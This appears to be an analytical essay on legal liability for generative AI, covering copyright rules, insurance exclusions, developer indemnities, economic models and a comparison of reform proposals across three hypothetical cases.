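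Weil concedes that developers will still take too much risk if near misses are unlikely, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones, but he doubts that either is true. Chen et al. are less optimistic. In their economic model, raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can stop firms from giving AI products too much autonomy. But when research aims specifically at reducing extreme risks, no liability rule produces the ideal result, and regulation can do better.

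Another proposal, from a Lawfare article, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one firm can pay, much as insurers in US states cover the obligations of a failed insurer. This would give developers a reason to monitor one another, but they would need access to their competitors' secrets to do it well. Their combined assets would also be too small to cover the worst cases.

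### What companies and insurers have already done

Developers such as Anthropic have responded to legal risk by filtering outputs. Filters let some copies through, as the extraction of *Harry Potter* from Claude showed, and they can also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The block also affected anyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI said it had blocked another name, David Mayer, by mistake.

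YouTube has much longer experience with automatic copyright matching. In the first half of 2021, its system made about 722 million claims against uploaded videos. Uploaders disputed about 0.5% of these and won 60% of the disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims were probably wrong. This excludes wrong claims that uploaders never disputed.

A developer can have good financial reasons to block too much. Suppose it earns 5 cents from each song and would owe $50,000 for an infringing one. It will block any song with more than a one in a million chance of infringing. If the song is worth $1 to the user and infringement would cost the owner $1,000, it would be better overall to block only songs with a risk above about one in a thousand. Reducing damages to the owner's actual loss would raise the developer's threshold to one in 20,000, which is still too low because the developer would ignore most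 of the song's value to the user.

Some companies have chosen licensed data instead. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, mainly on its own stock library and out-of-copyright works, and advertised it as safe for businesses. But about 5% of the training images came from AI tools, including a competitor's, according to press reports in 2024. Those images may carry traces of unlicensed pictures. Also in 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Such deals do not prove that developers license data because of legal risk, since they may also be paying for fresh, well-organised material that they could not easily collect themselves.

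Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have also offered business customers indemnities, which are promises to defend them against some intellectual property claims over outputs. Microsoft's requires customers to keep its filters on and not to try to infringe. The company that trained or chose the model therefore bears the cost of copying that its customers could not foresee, and customers have a reason to use the filters. Consumers usually get no indemnity, and the indemnities do not cover libel or bad medical advice.

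Insurers have moved in the opposite direction. In January 2026, ISO, an American organisation that writes standard insurance forms, introduced three clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies cover businesses for injuries and property damage they cause to others. They also cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright infringement in advertisements. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the differences between the three clauses as follows.

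| Clause | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed to use these or similar clauses. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause but does not show how many customers have it in their policies. An insurance lawyer quoted by Jergler in August 2026 thought widespread use would follow the filings. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no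 state-licensed insurer was selling a policy to replace the lost cover.

The law firm Fenwick compares this to the early history of insurance against hacking. Insurers first covered hacking losses without meaning to, then excluded them, and later sold separate policies. Econofact says insurers lack reliable data on AI losses, so they cannot predict their payouts. Some AI companies that could not buy enough cover have considered using investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its book settlement from its own funds.

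An exclusion's effect on safety depends on what insurers can observe. Shavell explains that if an insurer can see how careful customers are, it can charge careless ones more, which gives them the same reason to take care as if they were uninsured. If the insurer cannot, fully insured customers have less reason to take care. An exclusion may therefore make a rich developer more careful. But it is bad for a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website, since the firm cannot change how the developer trained the model and may be unable to pay a large judgment. The standard clauses depend on whether generative AI was involved, not on how well it was trained or tested, so they do not reward using a safer model.

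### Reasons not to know

If the law punishes companies for what they know, they have a reason to stay ignorant. Wilful patent infringement can triple the damages, and Patent Progress' *Protecting Inventors* (2019) says companies often stop their research staff from reading patents. Its author gives no figures and works for a trade association of technology companies, which are often sued over patents. But the practice is consistent with the incentives, and it works against one purpose of patents, which is to spread technical knowledge.

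AI developers have also become less open about their data. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source. The paper on Llama 2, later the same year, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Either lawsuits or competition could explain the change, and Meta did not say which. Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Break It Till You Make It*, predict that developers will document their datasets poorly because evidence that a work was included helps its owner prove copying. They also expect some developers to leave data collection and labelling to other companies.

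Under a strict output-based rule, ignorance is no excuse, so a developer gains by testing its model to find problems first. Under a rule that requires proof of copying, poor records help the developer unless the court holds the missing records against it. A training-based rule can require records directly, but the first disclosures under California's law show how little a company can say while complying. Fault-based rules have mixed effects. Negligence law can penalise a firm for failing to investigate, but a firm that does investigate creates documents that a claimant may later use to show that it knew of the danger. Grading remedies by blame, as Bell and Parchomovsky suggest, would also discourage investigation if courts treated ignorance as innocence.

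Yew and Hadfield-Menell also predict that companies will divide training to weaken copyright claims. In their example, Company A trains a general music model on many recordings, including Ariana Grande's, to represent songs as lists of numbers. Company B adds a part that completes melodies and trains it only on out-of-copyright music. The finished system produces a hit very similar to Grande's "Thank U, Next". Company A can say it only analysed music, and Company B can say it never used her songs.

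This defence seems weaker now than it did in 2023. The court held ROSS liable even though another firm had written its training memos and users never saw the copied text. But ROSS had commissioned the memos for its own product. A company that downloads a finished model can more plausibly say it knew nothing about the data, and Grande's publisher might have to obtain records from both companies. An output-based rule removes most of the benefit of dividing the work between companies, because whoever releases the song is liable, whichever company used the recordings.

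### An economic model of copyright rules

Economists have tried to predict how copyright rules would affect both authors and AI developers. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) analyzes a case in which an author decides how much to invest in a work before a developer decides how much to invest in an AI model. Using the work makes the model cheaper to train, but it also causes what Gans calls leakage, where some of the model's customers get the work's content from the AI instead of buying the work.

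He starts with "small" models, where it is clear whose work the developer wants and the two sides can negotiate. These include chatbots that retrieve and summarise particular sources, like the one in *Like Company v. Google*. Here copyright protection always does better than no protection. With or without it, the developer and author will agree on the use of the work whenever that benefits them jointly, so the law affects only the price. But the author invests before the negotiation, and will invest less if the developer may take the work without permission, because the author then expects a worse deal.

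Let L be the share of customers who could get the work through leakage and γ (gamma) measure how much good material reduces training costs. When 2γ is at least L, so that it is worth using the work at all, the author's chosen quality is

(1 − L) / 4 without copyright, and (2 − L + 2γ) / 8 with it.

If L is 0.4 and γ is 0.5, quality is 0.15 without copyright and 0.325 with it. The ideal quality in the model is 0.625, so authors invest too little even with copyright. The result depends on both sides being able to bargain, which Schrepel doubted was true of press publishers and Google.

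"Large" models train on so many works that negotiating over each one is impractical. In this case, a ban on unlicensed training protects authors but leaves the developer without their works. Having no copyright protection is better than a ban if

γ > A² / (2(1 − A)),

where A is average leakage. With average leakage of 0.2, γ has to exceed only 0.025. With leakage of 0.6, it has to exceed 0.45. So the case for free training is strong if models seldom replace the works they learned from, and weakens quickly as they do so more often.

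Gans finds that a third rule can do better than either. The developer may train on everything but must later pay any author whose losses from leakage exceed a set threshold. The payment equals the author's lost profits. This rule gives authors much of the protection of copyright without keeping any works out of training. In the model, a lower threshold is better as long as the developer can still make a profit after paying.

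This is close to an output-based rule, because payment depends on how the finished model affects sales. It differs from Rao's proposal of strict liability for similar outputs, since the developer would owe nothing if those outputs caused no lost sales. It also differs from current US law, under which a court can treat the training itself as infringement and award far more than the lost profits.

Gans's result is a prediction from assumptions, some of which remove the problems this comparison is about. Courts in his model know exactly how much each author lost, make no mistakes and cost nothing to run. The model counts only sales lost because the AI supplies the work's own content, not sales lost to the flood of different but competing novels that worried Judge Chhabria. If courts could not separate those two causes, they would often compensate the wrong authors.

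### Small and open-weight developers

Many of these responses are easier for large companies, which can buy licences, build filters and promise to defend their customers. A business choosing between two similar models may pick the one that comes with that promise, and a start-up cannot credibly make it. Fixed compliance costs also favour large companies. Record-keeping that costs $5 million a year is 0.05% of the revenue of a $10 billion company and half the revenue of a $10 million one. California's safety law avoids this by covering mainly the largest developers, but its training-data law applies to developers of any size.

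Strict liability for outputs would be particularly hard on developers that publish their weights. Under the earlier figures, a service that generates ten million songs might owe $500,000 for accidental duplicates, which it could recover by charging 5 cents more per song. A developer that gives its model away charges nothing per song, does not see the prompts and cannot add a filter to copies that other people already have, so keeping the model private would be safer. If only deployers were liable, developers could still publish, and a firm offering the model to the public could install filters and buy insurance if it were available, though people who ran the model on their own computers would seldom be worth suing.

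A rule requiring proof of copying gives developers a reason to keep their models closed, even though outsiders can best check open models for memorisation. Researchers could show how much of *Harry Potter* Llama had memorised because they could download the model and calculate its probabilities directly. Commercial models were harder to test. Publishing a model's weights therefore makes it easier for a copyright owner to sue.

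## What ways of combining the two have been proposed, and do they work?

Many proposals for AI liability start from either outputs or training and then add elements of the other. We can test them on Case A (a coincidentally similar song), Case B (harmful advice from a model trained on lawful data) and Case C (unlawful training data that the model never reproduces). Most of the proposals concern copyright, so applying them to Case B usually means asking what would happen if lawmakers extended them to injuries.

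### Liability for outputs

Rao, a former general counsel who set up Adobe's AI ethics programme, would leave training unrestricted and make providers strictly liable for substantially similar outputs. He argues that artists lose money when an output competes with their work, and that training data have many uses that harm no artist. He adds that providers can afford filters and choose the data. This last reason doesn't fit Case A, where the developer never chose the song. The provider would still have to pay, because Rao's rule requires neither intent nor proof of copying. Being careful would not protect it, since a filter cannot recognise an obscure song that the provider never collected.

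The owner would have to prove only similarity, which invites abuse. A company could buy the rights to thousands of forgotten songs and use software to search new AI music for matches.

Rao would also protect artists against "copy-similar" outputs, which imitate their style without infringing copyright. The artist would have to prove that the AI trained on their work and that someone meant to pass the output off as the artist's. A jury would then decide whether the output was original. The right would apply only to competitive harm, so it wouldn't cover a song made for fun but might cover a hit in the style of Taylor Swift. Since prompts would be important evidence of intent, a user could evade the rule by describing Swift's style without naming her.

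Foong (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, has a similar aim but would not extend copyright. Writing about Australian law, Foong warns against stretching the rule that copyright protects expression and not ideas. Foong argues that lawmakers should instead add regulation based on unfair competition law, which restrains businesses from exploiting other people's work or reputation. This regulation could cover distinctive styles and recognisable characters, and might lead to compensation schemes or technical guardrails. It would probably not apply in Case A, because an accidental match with an unknown song takes advantage of nobody's reputation. Deciding who owns a style that many artists share would be difficult. A developer might also comply by blocking artists' names while its model continued to draw in their styles when users described them.

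Google takes a broader position in its June 2026 policy paper, written by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. PYMNTS reports that Google wants training on public web data to remain fair use, with owners able to opt out through machine-readable instructions on their websites. Copyright disputes would then concern whether a particular output copies an existing work, however the output was made. This leaves Case A unclear, because the developer would be liable if "copies" means "resembles" but not if it means "derives from". Google's principle that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it would leave Case B to ordinary injury law. The principle would also seem to prohibit downloading pirated books in Case C, although Google presents its approach as one about outputs.

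Opt-out rules put the burden on copyright owners. An author can block scraping of her own site, but not of a fan site that has copied her stories. Digital Content Next, a publishers' group, objects that copyright law "is not an opt-out regime".

Colorado moved in Google's direction in May 2026, when it revised its AI law to focus on results. Businesses there must now tell consumers when AI materially influences a consequential decision that goes against them. The notice helps a rejected applicant find out about the software, but it doesn't by itself make anyone pay for a bad decision.

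### Users, notices and reasonable alternatives

Techdirt's *Copyright Liability On LLMs Should Mostly Fall On The Prompter*, by the lawyer Ira Rothken, proposes that users be liable for infringing outputs they request, provided that the developer acted in good faith and the model learned from works without replicating them. Rothken compares chatbots to video recorders, which people can use lawfully or unlawfully. He also notes that the same output may be fair use for a scholar and infringement for a publisher, and that the developer cannot know which kind of user is asking.

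The argument works for someone who asks for a newspaper article word for word, but not for someone who asks for something generic. Michael Goodyear's essay *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot for a love song and posts the result on YouTube, not realising that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". He could owe tens of thousands of dollars, though he had no practical way to check the lyrics and the developer could have filtered them. Rothken's rule would also let a developer release a model that recites songs and then blame the people who prompted it.

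In Case A, nobody would pay under Rothken's approach, because his rule decides who is responsible for infringement and nobody copied the song. If lawmakers extended the rule to Case B, the injured person would often bear the loss, because that person would often be the user. In Case C, much would depend on "good faith", which would be hard to show for a developer that knowingly downloaded pirated books.

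Goodyear would treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person that commits the infringement. Neither developers nor users would be automatically liable, but a developer would be responsible if it knew about the problem and contributed to it. Once the developer learned about Shane's lyrics, it would have to change the system to prevent similar infringements, which Goodyear calls "notice-and-revision". He argues that automatic liability would favour rich companies over new ones, and would not necessarily deter infringement because developers cannot fully control what their models produce.

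The main obstacle in the US is the Supreme Court's ruling in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), which held that knowing about infringement is not enough to make a provider contributorily liable. Cox had received 163,148 notices in about two years and, according to Sony, cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor, joined by only one other justice, would have kept the older test, which asked whether the provider materially contributed. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* predicts that the ruling will limit similar claims against generative AI companies. Goodyear's duty would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

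German law is more favourable to this idea. Search engines there must act on complaints about unlawful autocomplete suggestions, and Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, would apply similar duties to AI providers. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to stop an infringing output from recurring once the victim or a trusted organisation complained. Firms that supply models to businesses or release their weights would generally be exempt. Feng would require active monitoring only for unusually risky services, such as the one in a Chinese case where an image platform let users train and share add-on models of the superhero Ultraman.

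Feng would also protect providers that voluntarily check their outputs, by not presuming from the checks alone that they knew about an infringement. This would give providers less reason to avoid checking. The Munich court that ruled against Google over AI Overviews was stricter, because it treated the overviews as Google's own statements.

Duties that begin only when a provider is notified of a problem are easy for a careful provider to understand, but they do nothing for the first victim. In Case B, the person whose injury revealed the bad advice would get no compensation. In Case A, the owner could send a notice about a song that nobody copied. The provider is supposed to investigate, but blocking the song is cheaper, so a competitor could use false notices to suppress lawful music. Blocking is also imperfect. Feng points out that a filter designed to catch copies of training data cannot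 recognise false statements, and that users can get round it with a single instruction.

Anderson, in a student note for a New York University law journal, proposes judging developers by their precautions instead of their response to complaints. US law has protected makers of products with substantial lawful uses since the *Sony* video recorder case of 1984. Anderson objects that the law now makes it safer for a developer to publish a model and not monitor its use, because a developer that monitors its users can control them and so may be vicariously liable.

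Under Anderson's rule, a developer would be liable for its users' infringement if it failed to adopt a reasonable, available alternative that would have reduced the risk, and that failure made the product prone to infringement. The test resembles the one for defective products but also covers company policies. A court could ask whether the developer had removed duplicate works from its training data, filtered outputs, tested its safeguards by trying to break them, or banned repeat infringers. Congress could give companies that took such precautions some protection from vicarious liability.

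This would make a careful developer fairly safe from liability, though the developer might not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable. The claimant would normally have to identify the alternative, which is difficult when companies keep their methods secret. Companies could also avoid developing safeguards for fear that courts would then require them. Anderson accepts this risk, but would let courts hold it against developers if they refuse to allow outside research. Because *Cox* reaffirmed the rule that Anderson wanted judges to abandon, his proposal now seems to need legislation too.

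Anderson's rule wouldn't apply to Case A because it requires an infringement by the user, and nobody copied the song. It suits Case B well, since courts already compare designs in injury cases. It doesn't cover Case C, because Anderson sets aside whether training is lawful.

### Liability for the data

In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) assume for the sake of argument that a developer can remove a book's influence until its model behaves as if it had never seen the book. They argue that the developer would still be liable for the earlier copying, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft. The developer would also still have the time and money it saved. They therefore think courts should sometimes order remedies against the model itself, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it required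 the photo app Everalbum to delete models trained on users' pictures.

The argument is convincing for Case C, and the *Bartz* ruling on Anthropic's pirated library supports it. But Utsunomiya and colleagues apply it to all unauthorised training, which *Bartz* does not support. The court found fair use partly because there were no infringing outputs, so a developer that prevents such outputs from the start may have no infringement to cure.

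Utsunomiya and colleagues add that a developer can owe money even if copyright law permits the training. Courts have enforced licences and website terms that forbid scraping, and some have treated mass copying of a costly database as unfair competition. Those unfair competition rulings concern how the developer got its data, whereas Foong would use the principles of unfair competition law to control imitation.

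One proposal would replace opting out with opting in, so that developers could use a work only if a machine-readable signal gave permission. Collecting organisations would sell licences at standard prices, which Rao considers far-fetched. Developers would have to prove their compliance, using records and cryptographic methods that let an auditor confirm a work's absence without seeing the whole dataset. If an unauthorised work turned up, the developer would return to a version of the model saved before it was trained on that work and retrain from there. Since developers usually shuffle their data, copies of a popular novel may appear near the start, and the developer might have to repeat most of the training. Opting in is also open to fraud, because a pirate site could attach a permission signal to someone else's books.

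None of this helps in Cases A and B, where the developer obtained its data lawfully. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, wanted regulation to address AI harms in general, including dangerous ones, by focusing on data. They criticised the original draft of the EU's AI Act for requiring data to be error-free and complete, because no dataset is complete and the world changes after training. The final Act softened this requirement.

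Although Kretschmer and colleagues focus on data, their proposal would apply mainly after something had gone wrong. They divide liability according to the source of the problem and how often the system changes. If a country redesigns its number plates, the developer of a plate-reading camera should update the camera, but if a driver uses a fake plate, the car park operator bears the loss. For a chatbot that changes continually, the developer and deployer would be jointly liable for problems caused by people manipulating its data. Both would have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer could not use contracts to pass this duty to others.

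The weak point is that developers could escape liability by disclosing enough about their data. In Case B the data were lawful and it may be impossible to trace the bad advice to any of them, so disclosure would excuse the developer without helping the injured person. A developer could also publish more information than anyone could read. In Case C there would be no unlawful output to correct.

### Presuming infringement from a model's ancestry

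It is harder to trace a work through a series of models that train on one another's outputs. For this situation, Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose a presumption that borrows from a US criminal procedure rule excluding evidence the police found through an illegal search.

A court must first have ruled that training an earlier model infringed copyright. The copyright owner must then show that the new model derives principally from the earlier one, for example because the developer started from its weights or trained heavily on its outputs. The court would then presume that the new model was tainted. Unless the developer proved that the model came from independent, lawful sources or that the taint had been removed, selling it would be unlawful even if no output resembled the owner's work. Courts could order royalties, a temporary ban or,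 in exceptional cases, the model's destruction.

A presumption in a US federal court ordinarily requires the other side only to produce some evidence. Mukherjee and Chang would instead make the developer persuade the court. They cite a patent statute that can require a manufacturer to prove it did not use a patented process. Both rules shift the burden because only the defendant knows how it made the product. A developer could protect itself by keeping lists of its datasets, licences and model versions. Mukherjee and Chang would let a neutral expert examine these in private, and courts could penalise companies that destroyed records after a lawsuit became foreseeable.

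Requiring an earlier judgment protects developers from unproven accusations, but it also makes the rule easy to avoid. If a company settles before judgment, no court has found its model infringing, so the rule does not reach models derived from it. Developers could also mix an infringing model's outputs with enough other data to argue that the new model did not derive principally from them.

A deeper problem is that a distantly descended model may have inherited nothing that copyright protects. Mukherjee and Chang compare such a model to a DVD made from a stolen master recording, but the DVD contains the film, whereas the model may have learned only grammar and common plots. Lemley has warned that punishing everything that follows from an infringement would suppress valuable products that do not themselves infringe. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a useful new model could lose under their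 rule, but think this is necessary to stop companies from laundering data.

In Case A the presumption would not arise, because the developer's model had no infringing ancestor. In Case C ordinary copyright law would apply to the first model, and the presumption would apply to its successors.

### The three cases compared

| Proposal | Main burden of proof | Case A: coincidental song | Case B: harmful advice | Case C: unlawful data, no copied outputs |
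|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao's strict liability | Owner shows similarity | Provider pays | No claim | No claim |
| Google's approach, as PYMNTS reports it | Depends on existing law | Unclear | Existing injury law | Existing law on piracy |
| User liability, as in Techdirt | Owner shows infringement by the user | Nobody pays | No claim; if extended, user bears the loss | Developer safe if in good faith |
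| Feng's duties after notice | Victim gives notice and shows a failure to act | Nobody pays, but provider may block the song | No claim; if extended, only later victims | No claim |
| Anderson's reasonable alternatives | Claimant identifies a better precaution | Nobody pays | No claim; if extended, developer pays if careless | No claim |
| Foong's unfair competition principles | Depends on the legislation | Probably nobody pays | No claim | Only if outputs exploit a reputation |
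| Utsunomiya and colleagues' opt-in rule | Developer shows permission | Nobody pays | No claim | Developer pays |
| Kretschmer and colleagues' joint liability | Developer shows disclosure | Nobody pays | Developer and deployer may pay | No claim |
| Mukherjee and Chang's presumption | Owner shows ancestry, then developer shows clean sources | Nobody pays | No claim | Developer pays, and successors may too |

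A legislature could adopt more than one of these rules, because many of them concern different acts. It could punish unlawful downloading, as Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest, and use Anderson's test for infringing outputs. But if it combined the opt-in rule with Rao's, an owner might be paid twice for the same song, once for the training and once for the output.

### Are training records a complete defence or only evidence?

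Under Rao's rule, a developer gets no benefit from good training records. Another rule could make the records a complete defence, ending the case if they showed that the disputed song was not in the training data. Or a court could weigh them as evidence alongside everything else, including how closely the songs matched.

Suppose a developer's search of its records always comes back clean if the model did not copy the song, and wrongly comes back clean 5% of the time if it did. A clean search then divides the odds of copying by 20. If the similarity had led a court to think copying was 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1, a clean search lowers the probability to about 31% and the developer wins. If the match was so close that copying seemed 99.9% likely, the probability only falls to about 98%. The owner then wins if the records are only evidence, but loses if they are a complete defence.

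A complete defence is less generous if the developer must prove that the song was absent from the training data, because a near-perfect match between the output and the song would suggest that the developer's records were incomplete. If the developer only had to show that it kept approved records and that the song was not listed, the match would no longer matter. Developers could then keep tidy lists that left out a contractor's dataset or described pages of lyrics as "synthetic data". Even accurate training records are not enough if the product searched the web or the user pasted in the song, so a court would also need the logs of prompts and retrieved pages.

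In Case A, accurate records should clear the developer either way. A developer without records is worse off if the court presumes copying, as courts already presume some facts under the EU's product liability rules. The patent statute that Mukherjee and Chang cite is a useful model. For its presumption to apply, the claimant must show a substantial likelihood that the defendant used the patented process, and must have made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out which process the defendant used. A copyright version could require a close match and a request for records that was refused or turned up nothing, without requiring an earlier judgment.

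Suppose developers have good records for 70% of the 1,000 matching songs in the earlier example, of which 100 were coincidences. If courts follow the search results where records exist and presume copying where they don't, they wrongly hold developers liable for 30 coincidences and miss about 32 copies. If a wrong finding of liability is again ten times as bad as a miss, these errors do as much harm as about 332 misses, compared with 560 when owners must prove copying and 1,000 under the output-based rule. The presumption does less harm than requiring proof of copying only if good records exist for more than about 46% of the songs. The presumption should itself encourage developers to keep good records.

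Small firms that build on downloaded models would find this hardest, because they cannot produce records that the original developer never published. Mukherjee and Chang expect certified clean datasets to reduce the cost. The original developer could also check for these firms whether a particular song was in the data, without publishing the rest.
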